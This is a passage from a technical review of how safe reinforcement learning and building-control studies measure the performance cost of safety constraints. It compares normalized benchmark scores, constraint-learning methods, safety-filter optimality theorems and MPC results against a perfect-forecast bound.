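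How much this matters varies by task. On the half-cheetah, the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), which predicts actions from a target return and a target violation cost, scored 100 with a violation score of 0.01. Another algorithm, BCQ-Lag, scored 105 but incurred 18 times the permitted violation cost, so breaking the limit gained only about 5 points. BCQ-Lag's result also shows that a policy can score above 100 by doing better than every run it learned from.

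In the Goal, Button and Push tasks, the layout changes at random, and Liu and colleagues found no such clear trend. A robot that happens to start with an unobstructed path to its goal can earn a high return without any violations. The best recorded run may therefore be safe and still have a return that no policy can match on average, because $R_{\max}$ comes from one favorable layout and a policy's score is an average over many. Even an oracle with perfect foresight could average less than $R_{\max}$, because it can't choose the layout.

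The points missing from 100 therefore don't measure the performance lost to safety. Liu and colleagues trained one policy to imitate all the recorded runs and another to imitate only the safe ones. Across the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, the safe imitator averaged 34, which is 66 points short of 100. The other imitator averaged only 46, with three times the permitted violation cost, so 54 of those 66 points were missing even without a safety requirement. The gap between the two imitators was 12 points in both Safety-Gymnasium and Bullet-Safety-Gym, and 24 in MetaDrive. These gaps are only rough estimates of the performance lost to safety. The safe imitator had fewer runs to learn from, which could make the gap too large, while the other imitator copied many cautious runs, which could make it too small.

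### The same score under other budgets

Later papers keep the return formula but describe its inputs differently. *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) and *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) both take the highest and lowest returns from the dataset.

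| Paper | $R_{\max}$ and $R_{\min}$ | Violation score | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | One pair per task | $(J_c+\varepsilon)/(d+\varepsilon)$ | 20, 40 and 80 in Safety-Gymnasium; 10, 20 and 40 elsewhere |
| Guo and colleagues | From the dataset | $(J_c-C_{\min})/(d+0.1)$ | 10, with further tests at 20 and 30 |
| Keswani and colleagues | From the dataset | $J_c/d$ | 10 in Safety-Gymnasium; 5 elsewhere |

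On a task's full recordings, the two descriptions should give the same return score. They can differ when researchers use DSRL's filters, which delete some runs to make learning harder, so Liu and colleagues fixed one pair of values per task. Suppose the lowest return is 0 and a filter removes every run above 3,000 from recordings that originally went up to 4,000. A policy with a return of 2,700 then scores 67.5 on the task's scale and 90 on the filtered dataset's scale.

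Guo and colleagues use a violation formula that subtracts $C_{\min}$, presumably the lowest violation cost in the dataset. This makes no difference if at least one recorded run had no violations. But if the lowest violation cost were 3, a policy with a violation cost of 12 would score 0.89 and count as safe, even though it exceeds the budget of 10.

The change of budget probably matters more. $R_{\max}$ stays the same when the budget shrinks, so a stricter budget can lower the highest score available to a safe policy and change which policies count as safe. On the swimmer velocity task, CDT scored 66 in the tests by Liu and colleagues and passed with a violation score of 0.96. In the tests by Keswani and colleagues, it scored 67 but failed with a violation score of 1.47. Under the later budget of 10, that is a violation cost of 14.7, which would have met even the strictest of the original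 budgets.

Liu and colleagues also average each violation score over three budgets, which can hide a failure. A policy with a violation cost of 30 under every budget would score about 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375 for budgets of 20, 40 and 80. The average is 0.875, so the policy counts as safe even though it exceeded the strictest budget by 50%.

Matching the budgets isn't enough to make scores comparable. On the half-cheetah, CDT scored 97 in the tests by Keswani and colleagues but 48 in those by Guo and colleagues, with a budget of 10 in both. Guo and colleagues left CDT at its default settings, which may explain some of the difference.

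### Learning an unwritten rule

DSRL's recordings include the violation cost of every step, so someone must already have defined what counts as a violation. That can be difficult, and a driving company might find it easier to recognise an aggressive lane change than to write a formula for one. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) introduces a method called RLSF for such cases. An evaluator looks at a run in segments and marks a segment unsafe if it contains any unsafe state. The algorithm gives each state its segment's label, then treats a state as unsafe if it appears more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones. PPO-Lagrangian learns a policy using these inferred violations. In the experiments, the evaluator was a script that knew the true rule.

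RLSF tends to be too cautious, because it labels harmless states as unsafe when they often occur near dangerous ones. Chirra and colleagues prove that, with sufficient feedback, a policy that satisfies the inferred rule also satisfies the true one. Such a policy may still lose return by avoiding harmless states. On Car Circle, where this bias was fairly strong, RLSF's return was 35% lower than that of the best run of PPO-Lagrangian with the true rule. RLSF's return rose when Chirra and colleagues loosened the budget to compensate for the bias.

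Other methods learn constraints from comparisons of which of two runs is safer. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) notes that a model can rank every run correctly and still get the average violation cost wrong, and the budget limits that average. Real violation costs often have a long tail, because one collision tends to lead to more. The standard Bradley–Terry preference model tends to miss this tail and so underestimates the average. The paper's method, PbCRL, pushes the estimated violation costs of unsafe runs further above the limit.

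Li and colleagues call PPO-Lagrangian with the true violation costs an "oracle upper bound". On their Goal task, with a budget of 20, the results were:

| Agent | Return | Violation cost |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle (PPO-Lagrangian with the true rule) | 23.50 | 20.70 |
| PbCRL | 23.41 | 18.50 |
| Standard preference model | 24.26 | 26.97 |
| RLSF | 5.78 | 8.20 |

The agent with the standard preference model earned 3% more than the oracle by breaking the limit more often, so the difference isn't evidence of better safe behaviour. The oracle also slightly exceeded the limit on this task and on two of the other five.

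RLSF's return was 75% below the oracle's here. In Chirra and colleagues' Point Goal tests it was only 6% below, even though they compared RLSF's average with the oracle's best run. Their budget was looser, at 40, and their evaluator labelled every state separately. Li and colleagues attribute RLSF's low return to learning from segments, which led it to overestimate violations. The performance lost by not knowing a rule therefore seems to depend heavily on how detailed the feedback is.

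### The swimmer: a loss of 59% or 1%

Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, study a crowd of simulated users who want different things but share a safety rule. Some might want a robot to move fast and others slowly, while all want it to stay out of certain areas. Their algorithm learns a set of skills from the users' choices between pairs of runs. For a new task, a higher-level policy combines these skills to maximise reward, without further safety information. Every skill should follow the shared rule, so combinations of skills should too. The algorithm has two versions: Safe-VPL learns a model of what users want and then trains the skills on it, while Safe-CPL learns the skills directly from the choices.

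In the main experiments, the oracle is CDT, given the true safety signal and a target of zero violations. A reward-only agent ignores safety. Lin and Brown give random behaviour a score of 0 and the oracle a score of 1:

$$R_{\text{norm}}=\frac{R-R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{oracle}}-R_{\text{random}}}.$$

Their results allow two calculations of how much Safe-CPL loses. The percentages below are shares of the reward-only agent's or the oracle's improvement over random behaviour.

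| Task | Reward-only agent | Oracle | Safe-CPL | Loss against reward-only | Loss against oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 1.04 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 6% | 2% |
| Run | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 3% | 3% |
| Circle | 1.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 28% | 9% |
| Ant velocity | 1.23 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 38% | 24% |
| Swimmer velocity | 2.39 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 59% | 1% |
| Half-cheetah velocity | 1.85 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 50% | 8% |

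On the swimmer task, Safe-CPL's loss is 59% against the reward-only agent but 1% against the oracle. The reward-only agent scores 1.40 higher than Safe-CPL and 1.39 higher than the oracle, so knowing the rule would have recovered almost none of the loss. On Run, the reward-only agent and the oracle have the same score, although only the oracle avoids violations. The rule therefore appears not to lower the score on that task, and Safe-CPL's 3% loss must come from something else.

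### What the gap to the oracle measures

The oracle in these papers is a trained agent, so it may fall short of the full-knowledge safe oracle. Write $\pi_{\text{told}}$ for the trained agent that knows the rule, and $\hat\pi$ for the one that has to infer it. Then

$$V_{\text{free}}-J_r(\hat\pi)=\underbrace{(V_{\text{free}}-V_{\text{oracle}})}_{\text{the rule itself}}+\underbrace{(V_{\text{oracle}}-J_r(\pi_{\text{told}}))}_{\text{shortfall of the trained oracle}}+\underbrace{(J_r(\pi_{\text{told}})-J_r(\hat\pi))}_{\text{reported gap}}.$$

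Both agents are supposed to obey the same rule, so the return lost to the rule is missing from both scores and cancels out of the reported gap. The gap therefore measures the loss from having to infer the rule, plus any difference in how well the two agents learn. A company could use it to decide whether to pay for a precise definition of unsafe driving or rely on feedback, but it wouldn't help a regulator decide whether the rule is worth the lost performance.

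Safe-CPL and CDT are very different learning algorithms, and that difference can distort the gap. Chirra and colleagues mostly avoid this problem. They trained a robot called Doggo with PPO-Lagrangian, once with the true rule and once with a rule that RLSF had inferred while training a simpler robot. The inferred rule lowered the return by 26% on a Circle task and 17% on a Goal task, and violations fell too. With only three seeds, the Goal result could easily be noise.

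An agent that obeys the constraint can therefore beat a trained oracle by learning better. On Circle, Lin and Brown tested a simpler method that adds a reward inferred from the crowd's choices to the task reward. It scored 1.09 with no violations, so the oracle's policy wasn't the best safe one. Using 1.09 as the baseline raises Safe-CPL's loss from 9% to 17%. It also lowers the estimated loss from the rule itself, measured as the drop from the reward-only agent's 1.27, from 21% to 14%.

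The swimmer's 1% also depends on a weak oracle. An agent that learned from judgements about safety alone scored 1.34, with 1.4% of the reward-only agent's violations. Safe-CPL also had some violations, at 0.5%. If so few violations are acceptable, the safety-only agent is the best known, and Safe-CPL scored 26% below it.

*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) reports a similar result for PreSa, which learns a policy directly from preferences and safety labels. PreSa outperformed offline safe algorithms that had the true reward and violation cost. Knowing the rule can't make an ideal learner perform worse, so PreSa probably did better because it avoids the difficult constrained reinforcement learning problem that the other algorithms still have to solve.

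The choice of oracle algorithm can change the gap as much as the quality of the feedback does. Chirra and colleagues gave the true rule to two algorithms, PPO-Lagrangian and a self-imitation method. On Point Push, each algorithm's best run stayed within the budget, and these runs earned 6.00 and 10.84. RLSF averaged 2.68, so its loss from not knowing the rule is 55% against the first oracle and 75% against the second.

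## Safety filters: the claim that safety costs nothing

A *safety filter* separates safety from the task. One component proposes actions that should earn reward, and the filter replaces any that could lead to a violation. Oh and colleagues prove that a good enough filter need not lower performance relative to the best safe policy. Many researchers expect a loss because the filter keeps overriding actions chosen for the task, but Oh and colleagues call it a misconception that "enforcing safety inevitably limits the agent's attainable performance". Because their baseline already follows the safety rule, the theorem doesn't cover any performance loss caused by the rule itself.

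### The perfect filter

Oh and colleagues add a failure set $\mathcal F$ to an ordinary Markov decision process. The set contains the states that must never occur, such as a robot touching a pillar. In the resulting *safety-critical Markov decision process*, a policy must maximise its expected discounted return under the hard constraint that the probability of ever entering $\mathcal F$ is zero.

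Staying out of $\mathcal F$ for now isn't enough. The cart in the first section, for example, could still have the required clearance but be moving too fast to keep it. The *maximal controlled-invariant safe set*, $\Omega^*$, leaves out such states. It is the largest set of states within which some policy can keep the system forever without failure. In any state $s$ of this set, the safe actions are those that are certain to keep the system inside it:

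$$\mathcal A_{\text{safe}}(s)=\{a:\ \Pr(s'\in\Omega^*\mid s,a)=1\}.$$

A *perfect filter* $\phi$ meets two conditions everywhere in $\Omega^*$: its output is always a safe action, and it doesn't change a proposed action that is already safe. A filter that makes the cart brake at every step might meet the first condition, but it fails the second.

The *filtered process* treats the filter as part of the environment. The agent proposes $a$, the environment carries out $\phi(s,a)$, and the agent receives the reward for $\phi(s,a)$. The agent needs no information about the filter, since it experiences the filter's effects like those of any other feature of the environment.

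### Why the filter costs nothing

The theorem has three parts. First, training is safe from the first step if every episode starts in $\Omega^*$. Second, an algorithm that converges on ordinary decision processes with bounded rewards also converges on the filtered process, because the filtered process is an ordinary decision process. Third, if a policy's return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best return in the filtered process, then running that policy through the same filter in the original process gives a return within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy's return.

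The third part follows from comparing two equations. In the safety-critical process, the best achievable value satisfies

$$V(s)=\max_{a\in\mathcal A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E[V(s')\mid s,a]\big\},$$

where $\gamma<1$ is the discount factor. (For continuous actions, the proof uses a supremum instead of a maximum.) In the filtered process it satisfies

$$V(s)=\max_{a\in\mathcal A}\big\{r(s,\phi(s,a))+\gamma\,\mathbb E[V(s')\mid s,\phi(s,a)]\big\}.$$

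The second maximum is over all actions, safe or not. But the filter never lets an unsafe action through, and the agent can carry out any safe action by proposing it. The actions that can be carried out are therefore exactly the safe ones, so the two maxima are equal. Discounting gives each equation only one bounded solution, so the best values are equal too.

This argument holds whichever safe action the filter substitutes. A poor substitute can slow learning, but an optimal agent can always avoid it by proposing a better safe action.

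### What the baseline leaves out

In the notation of the first section, the theorem compares the filtered policy's value with $V_{\text{oracle}}$, the value of the full-knowledge safe oracle. This comparison excludes the loss from the constraint itself, $V_{\text{free}}-V_{\text{oracle}}$, because both policies obey the constraint. It also excludes the loss from missing knowledge, because a perfect filter must know exactly which actions are safe in the true system.

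The safe limit on the dry road is 8, so a perfect filter allows any speed up to 8. Suppose an over-cautious filter caps the speed at 5, and the robot learns to drive as fast as its filter allows.

| Baseline | Cost with the perfect filter | Cost with the cap at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained optimum (10) | 2 | 5 |
| Full-knowledge safe oracle (8) | 0 | 3 |
| Best policy under the same filter (8 or 5) | 0 | 0 |

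The zero in the last row doesn't show whether the filter is good. The proof still holds if we replace "safe actions" with "actions the filter permits", so a robot that learns perfectly under a cap of 1 would also have a cost of zero against the best policy under that cap. The result is informative only when the filter permits every safe action.

In practice, filters often block some safe actions too. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues note in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) that engineers commonly replace the true set of safe actions with a simpler convex set inside it to make the calculations tractable. Missing knowledge can also make a filter stricter. A designer who couldn't tell whether the road was wet or dry would have to cap the speed at 4.

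### The Goal and Circle experiments

Oh and colleagues tested the idea in Safety-Gymnasium with a simulated two-wheeled car. In the Goal task, the car drives to a fixed target without hitting any of four pillars or crossing a surrounding wall. In the Circle task, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle and must stay inside a square wall. They ran each method with five random seeds, training for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

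The two filters use the same learned safety policy. The value-based filter uses a neural network to judge whether a proposed action is safe and, if not, switches to the safety policy. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the safety policy, and allows the action only if the car stops without a violation. A stopped car stays safe, so this check guarantees safety. It may still be too strict, because it rejects an action whenever this safety policy fails to stop the car, even if a better policy could. Neither filter is therefore known to be perfect in the theorem's sense.

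With both filters, the task policy was trained using SAC (soft actor-critic). The filtered policies were compared with unfiltered SAC and with CPO, the constrained algorithm from the benchmark section.

| | Goal | Circle |
|---|---|---|
| Return, rollout-based filter | About the same as SAC | Highest |
| Return, value-based filter | About the same as SAC | About the same as SAC |
| Return, CPO | Much lower within the budget, similar after longer training | Very low within the budget, similar to SAC after longer training |
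| Violations in training, rollout-based filter | None | None |
| Violations in training, value-based filter | Some, but fewer than SAC or CPO | Some, but fewer than SAC or CPO |
| Most violations in training | CPO | SAC |

Oh and colleagues conclude that filtered agents perform as well as or better than "unconstrained baselines". But the unfiltered SAC agent was not really unconstrained, because its episodes ended at the first violation. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in training, an agent earning 1 per step would lose future rewards worth up to 99 by hitting a wall. This is a heavy penalty, and Oh and colleagues acknowledge that it implicitly encourages safe behaviour. SAC's violations did level off during training.

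The experiment therefore compares two ways of teaching an agent to avoid walls. It supports the claim that a filter does this at least as well as ending the episode, with far fewer violations. It doesn't estimate the reward the car could get if it were free to drive through walls. Estimating that would require an agent whose episodes continue after a violation, as PPO's do in most of the benchmarks above.

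Even that agent might not have earned much more on these two tasks. The circle lies inside the wall, so the most rewarding path is already safe, and on Goal the shortest route often misses the pillars. The rule probably reduces reward only slightly in either task, which makes them weak tests of whether safety constraints generally have little effect on performance.

The filtered agent earned a higher return on Circle because the unfiltered agent had not found the better way of driving. PPO had likewise missed a better policy when safe agents beat it, so neither result is evidence of a negative cost of safety. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter helped by removing unproductive crashes from the training data.

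The training budgets also leave out the training needed to make the filter. The safety policy took 2 million steps to train, 20 times the budget for the Goal task. The count of zero violations starts only after that training, during which the safety policy presumably had to crash in simulation to learn where the danger was. One filter can serve many tasks if the robot and the hazards stay the same, so the extra training may be worthwhile, but a comparison on a single task should include it.

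### Whether filters hinder learning

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) supports the pessimistic view of filters. It shows that a filter that replaces an unsafe action with the closest safe one can produce a poor policy if the learning algorithm ignores the replacement.

Suppose a robot picks a steering angle, and the best route is through a gap at +6. The gap is unsafe, so a safety filter allows only angles up to +4. At +4 the robot gets stuck beside the gap and earns 1, while a detour at −5 earns 7. A policy trained without the filter proposes +6, which the filter changes to +4, so the robot earns 1. A policy trained with the filter learns that proposing +6 earns 1 and proposing −5 earns 7, so it takes the detour.

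Gros and colleagues proposed a similar remedy for Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action. The robot should pick the safe action with the highest estimated value, instead of picking the best action overall and then correcting it. For methods that adjust a policy directly, they derived corrections that account for the filter. Their result is compatible with the theorem because the loss they describe comes from learning that doesn't account for the filter.

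Oh and colleagues reply that earlier work lacked a proof of optimality for learning with a filter, and they suspect this is why so many researchers believe filters limit performance. They accept that a policy unaware of its filter may keep proposing unsafe actions and make the system oscillate, so they propose training the policy with the same filter it will have in deployment.

This answers what the best achievable return is, but not how quickly an agent reaches it. Markgraf and colleagues study *action aliasing*, in which a filter maps many unsafe proposals to the same safe action. With a speed cap of 8, for instance, proposals of 9 and 10 lead to the same speed and the same reward, so the learner gets no indication that 9 was closer to the cap.

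Markgraf and colleagues compare two designs: treating the filter as part of the environment, as Oh and colleagues do, or building it into the policy, so that the learning signal passes through the filter. The best achievable values are equal under mild assumptions. In experiments, however, aliasing, in which the filter maps several unsafe actions to the same safe one, did more harm when the filter was inside the policy, where it can cancel part of the learning signal. A common remedy for filters in the environment is to penalize each correction in proportion to its size. Markgraf and colleagues adapted this penalty to filters in the policy, which could then match or beat filters in the environment. A safety filter that doesn't lower performance in the limit can therefore still lower it considerably after any realistic amount of training.

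Adding a filter only after training can be much worse. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to games between two robots, where a robot that causes a violation loses immediately. The paper proves that if both players learn equilibrium strategies while using perfect filters, neither can gain by switching to another safe policy. The proof doesn't cover an opponent willing to take unsafe actions.

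Wu and colleagues simulated a game in which four-legged robots race to reach each other's end of a small field. Robots trained with a learned filter won 76.5% of their games. When the researchers added that filter to four kinds of robot that had trained without one, the share of games without a violation rose by up to 22 percentage points, but no win rate changed by more than 7.4 points, and all stayed far below 76.5%.

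The filter lowered the win rate more in a version with one attacker and one defender. Robots whose training episodes had ended at the first violation, like the SAC agent above, won 68% of their games without the filter and 46% with it. About 70% of their games were free of violations in both cases. Measuring the performance loss from safety by adding a filter to a finished policy would give 22 percentage points here, but much of that loss probably occurred because the policy never learned to work with the filter.

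### Filters that are themselves learned

For complicated robots, nobody can compute $\Omega^*$ exactly, so the filter has to be learned too. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) train one neural network to predict the worst future harm after an action and another to correct dangerous proposed actions. The task policy then learns with PPO through this filter. They apply the theorem of Oh and colleagues to the ideal version of their method, but state that it provides no guarantee for the learned filter, which is an approximation.

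One of their tests is simple enough to solve by hand, which allows comparison with a true oracle. The controller sets the acceleration of a mass moving along a line. The mass must stay within 1 unit of the origin, but the reward is highest at 2 units on either side. All returns are negative, so the losses below are given as differences, not percentages.

| Controller | Return | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|
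| Analytical safe oracle | −219.4 | 100% |
| FAITH | −220.6 | 100% |
| FAITH without training the policy through the filter | −230.5 | 97.5% |
| PPO with a filter based on a poor model | −187.5 | 0% |

FAITH scores only 1.3 below the safe oracle. When the policy is trained without the filter, the gap grows to 11.1 and some runs become unsafe. The unsafe controller in the last row scores 31.9 above the oracle, and the unconstrained optimum must score at least as high as that controller. The safety rule itself therefore lowers the best achievable score by at least 31.9, about 25 times the loss from FAITH's imperfections. A report that used only the safe oracle as its baseline would show almost no performance loss from safety.

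Zhang and colleagues use a different baseline for a humanoid robot that must keep its whole body out of a protected area, such as the space around a person. No oracle is available, so they compare FAITH with a PPO policy trained without safety terms. When the robot only has to walk, FAITH keeps 97% of the unfiltered return and raises the share of safe runs from 80% to 99.95%.

In a harder task, the robot is pushed at the start. FAITH earns a reward of 80.0, compared with 123.2 without a filter, a loss of 35%, while the share of safe runs rises from 22% to 85%. The robot has learned to fall away from the protected area when it can't both stay upright and avoid the area, and falling reduces its reward. Some starting states may lie outside the set where safety is possible, and the theorem wouldn't apply to those even with a perfect filter.

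A simpler filter in the same test kept 84.5% of runs safe, with a return of 115.5. FAITH kept 0.9 percentage points more runs safe, but its return was 31% lower. It also intruded less deeply into the protected area in episodes where every method failed. Whether the added safety is worth the lower return depends on how bad a collision would be. But making this robot reasonably safe doesn't require a 35% loss of return, since the simpler filter is nearly as safe and loses only 6%.

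### Bounds against a comparator or the original policy

Other theorems use baselines that the filter might override. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) lets the user pick any comparator policy $\pi^*$, safe or not. During training, a backup policy takes over whenever a proposed action is too dangerous compared with the action the backup would take. For the learner, the episode then ends with a reward of −1, so it learns to avoid interventions. After training, it runs without the filter.

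Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there and earns nothing more. If the learned policy $\hat\pi$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy in this modified training process, then

$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)\ \le\ \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,P(\pi^*)+\varepsilon,$$

where $P(\pi^*)$ is the probability, averaged over time with discounting, that the comparator would have triggered an intervention.

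This is because, in the modified process, the comparator incurs a penalty of 1 and loses future rewards worth at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ each time it triggers an intervention. The total loss is at most $2/(1-\gamma)$, so its score falls by at most that amount times $P(\pi^*)$. The learned policy scores at most $\varepsilon$ below the comparator in the modified process, and its return in the real process is at least as high as its score in the modified one.

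The largest possible return is $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the first term of the bound is $2P(\pi^*)$ times that maximum. A comparator that triggers interventions 1% of the time can be better by at most 2% of the maximum, plus $\varepsilon$. If it triggers them 50% of the time or more, the bound is useless, because no policy can lose more than the maximum.

If the intervention rule is the cap of 5 on the road, a comparator that drives at 5 never triggers it, and the bound reduces to $\varepsilon$. The safe oracle at 8 and the unconstrained optimum at 10 both trigger the rule immediately, so the bound for each is close to twice the maximum return, even though their real advantages are only 3 and 5. The bound is valid against any baseline, but it is useful only against policies that rarely trigger the rule.

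Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, compare a filtered policy $\tilde\pi$ with the same policy $\pi$ before filtering. Their bound is

$$J(\pi)-J(\tilde\pi)\ \le\ \frac{\sqrt2\,\gamma\,A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{D},$$

where $A_{\max}$ is the most that one action can be better or worse than the original policy's average choice, and $D$ is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the filtered and original choices in any state. The less the filter changes, the smaller the possible loss.

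The bound is very loose for long tasks. With $\gamma=0.99$, $A_{\max}=1$ and a modest divergence of 0.01, it allows a loss of about 1,400, although rewards between 0 and 1 per step cannot add up to more than 100. If the original policy spreads its choices over a continuous range and the filter returns one definite action, the divergence is infinite and the bound is uninformative.

This baseline suits someone who already has a policy and wants to know how a filter would affect it. But it has the same weaknesses as present practice and PPO, since the original policy may be unsafe or perform poorly.

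Jun and Joa's experiments don't quite measure the difference that they bound. A simulated car had to reach one of four parking places among obstacles, and with the new filter and a two-second planning horizon it succeeded without a collision in 99 of 100 runs. In the layout where a wall blocked the preferred places, the average return was 366. They compared this with a return of 528 for the unfiltered policy, a gap of 31%, but the unfiltered policy was run in a car park without any obstacles. Even a perfect driver would have lost some of that 31% by going around the wall, and measuring how much would require a safe oracle in the same car park.

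## Heating and cooling a building: MPC against a perfect weather forecast

The parking experiment lacked a safe oracle that faced the same obstacles as the filtered car. Building researchers can come close to having one, because they can simulate a year of recorded weather with a controller that knows the weather in advance. *Use of model predictive control and weather forecasts* (Oldewurtel, Parisio and colleagues, 2012) compares such a controller with current practice and with two kinds of MPC that rely on real forecasts.

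In this case, a comfort constraint stands in for a safety constraint. Making an office a degree too warm rarely hurts anyone, but the mathematical problem is the same. The controller minimises energy use while keeping the room temperature within limits, and stricter limits generally take more energy.

Each simulation covers one room for the year 2007. Every hour, the controller sets the heating, cooling, ventilation, blinds and lights. Some actions, such as opening the blinds to let in the sun or cooling water by evaporation, use little energy, while boilers and chillers use a lot. Walls and floors store heat for hours, so a controller that expects a hot afternoon can cool the building the night before using little energy. Controllers are scored on how little non-renewable primary energy they use over the year.

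### The four controllers

*Rule-based control* is current practice. It follows rules of the form "if this condition holds, take that action" and uses no weather forecast. The researchers used the best rule-based controller they knew of that moved the blinds once an hour, as the other controllers did.

*Deterministic MPC* plans 24 hours ahead and treats the Swiss weather service's forecast as exact. *Stochastic MPC* uses the same forecasts with a statistical model of their errors, and it limits the probability of leaving the comfort range.

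The *performance bound* runs the same algorithm as deterministic MPC but is given the actual weather in advance, so nobody could build it. *Energy Efficient Building Climate Control using Stochastic Model Predictive Control*, an earlier paper by Oldewurtel, Parisio and colleagues, calls it "an ultimate bound on what any controller can achieve". In the terms of the first section, it is a safe clairvoyant oracle, so it is a bound only for controllers that stay within the comfort limits. The computed value is also approximate, because the program repeatedly solves a simplified version of the problem and plans six or seven days at a time, depending on the paper, instead of the whole year.

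### How a probability becomes a margin

Let $\hat T_t$ be the temperature that the controller plans for hour $t$, and let $e_t$ be the error caused by unexpected weather, so that the actual temperature is $\hat T_t+e_t$. Oldewurtel and colleagues assume that this error follows a normal distribution. Write $\sigma_t$ for its standard deviation, and suppose its mean is zero. If the temperature may exceed the upper limit $T_{\max}$ with probability at most $\alpha$, the chance constraint is

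$$\Pr(\hat T_t+e_t\le T_{\max})\ge 1-\alpha.$$

Subtracting $\hat T_t$ from both sides of the inequality inside the brackets and dividing by $\sigma_t$ leaves a standard normal variable on the left. With $\Phi$ for the standard normal cumulative distribution, the constraint becomes

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{T_{\max}-\hat T_t}{\sigma_t}\right)\ge 1-\alpha
\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad
\hat T_t\le T_{\max}-\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)\,\sigma_t .$$

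The random error has disappeared, leaving a tightened constraint. The same steps raise the lower limit. The margin is 1.28 standard deviations for $\alpha=10\%$, 1.64 for 5% and 2.33 for 1%. At 50% the margin is zero, which gives the same limit as the deterministic controller. That controller has an even chance of crossing the limit when it plans to stay exactly on it.

Suppose each hour's forecast error shifts the room temperature by an independent amount with a standard deviation of 0.1°C, and the shifts don't fade. After 24 hours their combined standard deviation is $0.1\sqrt{24}\approx0.49$°C, so limiting the probability of a violation to 5% requires a margin of 0.81°C. This margin shrinks a comfort range of 21–25°C to about 21.8–24.2°C.

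The margin increases energy use in two ways. A building loses heat roughly in proportion to the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures. If it is 1°C outside, holding the room at 21.8°C instead of 21°C takes about 4% more heat. The narrower range also means the building can store less heat from the sun or coolness from the night, about 40% less in this example, so it has to use the boiler and chiller more often.

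A margin calculated this way is larger than necessary because it assumes the controller will stick to its plan whatever the weather does, when in reality the controller measures the errors and corrects for them. Stochastic MPC includes these corrections in the plan by making each future action a fixed amount plus a linear response to the errors observed by then. If the corrections cancelled half of every error except the most recent one, the 24-hour margin in the example would fall from 0.81 to 0.43 K. The corrections need spare heating or cooling capacity, which limits how far the margin can shrink. To keep the calculation manageable, Oldewurtel and colleagues chose the response rules in advance and left them unchanged all year.

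### Results from 1,280 simulated cases

The researchers first compared rule-based control with the performance bound, because if the gap was small, no controller could do much better than rule-based control. They made this comparison in 1,280 cases, one for each combination of five heating and cooling systems, four European cities, four facade orientations, and two options each for insulation standard, construction weight, window area and internal heat.

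The study measured discomfort in kelvin-hours. One kelvin-hour means the room was 1 K outside its temperature limits for one hour, or 0.5 K for two. The study treated about 70 kelvin-hours a year as tolerable, based on European building standards. Rule-based control exceeded this limit in many cases, and the study kept the 1,228 in which discomfort under rule-based control stayed below 300 kelvin-hours.

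In more than half of the cases, rule-based control used over 40% more energy than the performance bound. That percentage is relative to the bound's energy. Oldewurtel, Gyalistras and colleagues note in *Increasing Energy Efficiency in Building Climate Control using Weather Forecasts* that an earlier study in the same project divided by the energy of rule-based control. A controller that uses 40% more energy than the bound would save 29% of its own energy by matching it, so the same gap can be reported as either figure.

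The comparison also somewhat favors rule-based control. The performance bound has no violations, while a rule-based controller could have up to 300 kelvin-hours of violations and still be included. Adjusting the rules to meet the tolerable level would probably have increased their energy use and widened the gap. The number of excluded cases is also unclear. The 2012 paper implies 52, or 4%, but Oldewurtel and colleagues give a total of 1,472 cases with the same 1,228 retained, which would mean 17% were excluded. The excluded cases are those in which rule-based control kept the room least comfortable.

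The researchers then tested the MPC controllers on only selected buildings, because these simulations took much more computing. In 18 cases, deterministic MPC generally exceeded 70 kelvin-hours by more than rule-based control did. Stochastic MPC, tested on six of those cases, stayed below 70 kelvin-hours and used less energy than rule-based control in all six, and had fewer violations in four. The researchers chose the cases partly for their large potential savings, so a typical office would probably gain less.

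### With the heating off

None of these studies uses the unconstrained optimum as a baseline. Without a comfort constraint, the best policy for a controller that minimises energy is to switch everything off, whereas a robot without a safety constraint still has a goal to reach.

Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, reached this policy in a simulation of a Brussels house with a heat pump. Their controller minimised energy use plus a weight times the comfort violation. At low weights, the best choice was not to heat at all, which led to 2,390 kelvin-hours of violation in two weeks, an average of about 7 K outside the limits.

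That baseline uses no energy, so the difference attributed to comfort is the controller's total energy use, and the percentage increase is undefined. The comparison could help someone decide whether to heat an empty building, but it can't show whether a controller is efficient unless they already know how much energy comfort requires.

### What separates a real controller from the bound

The performance bound is more useful because it also has to meet the comfort limits. The gap between it and stochastic MPC combines the energy wasted on plans made for the wrong weather with the extra energy used to keep a safety margin. A perfect forecast removes both, since the margin is a multiple of $\sigma_t$, which is zero when there are no forecast errors. The gap doesn't measure how much energy the comfort limits add, because both controllers face them.

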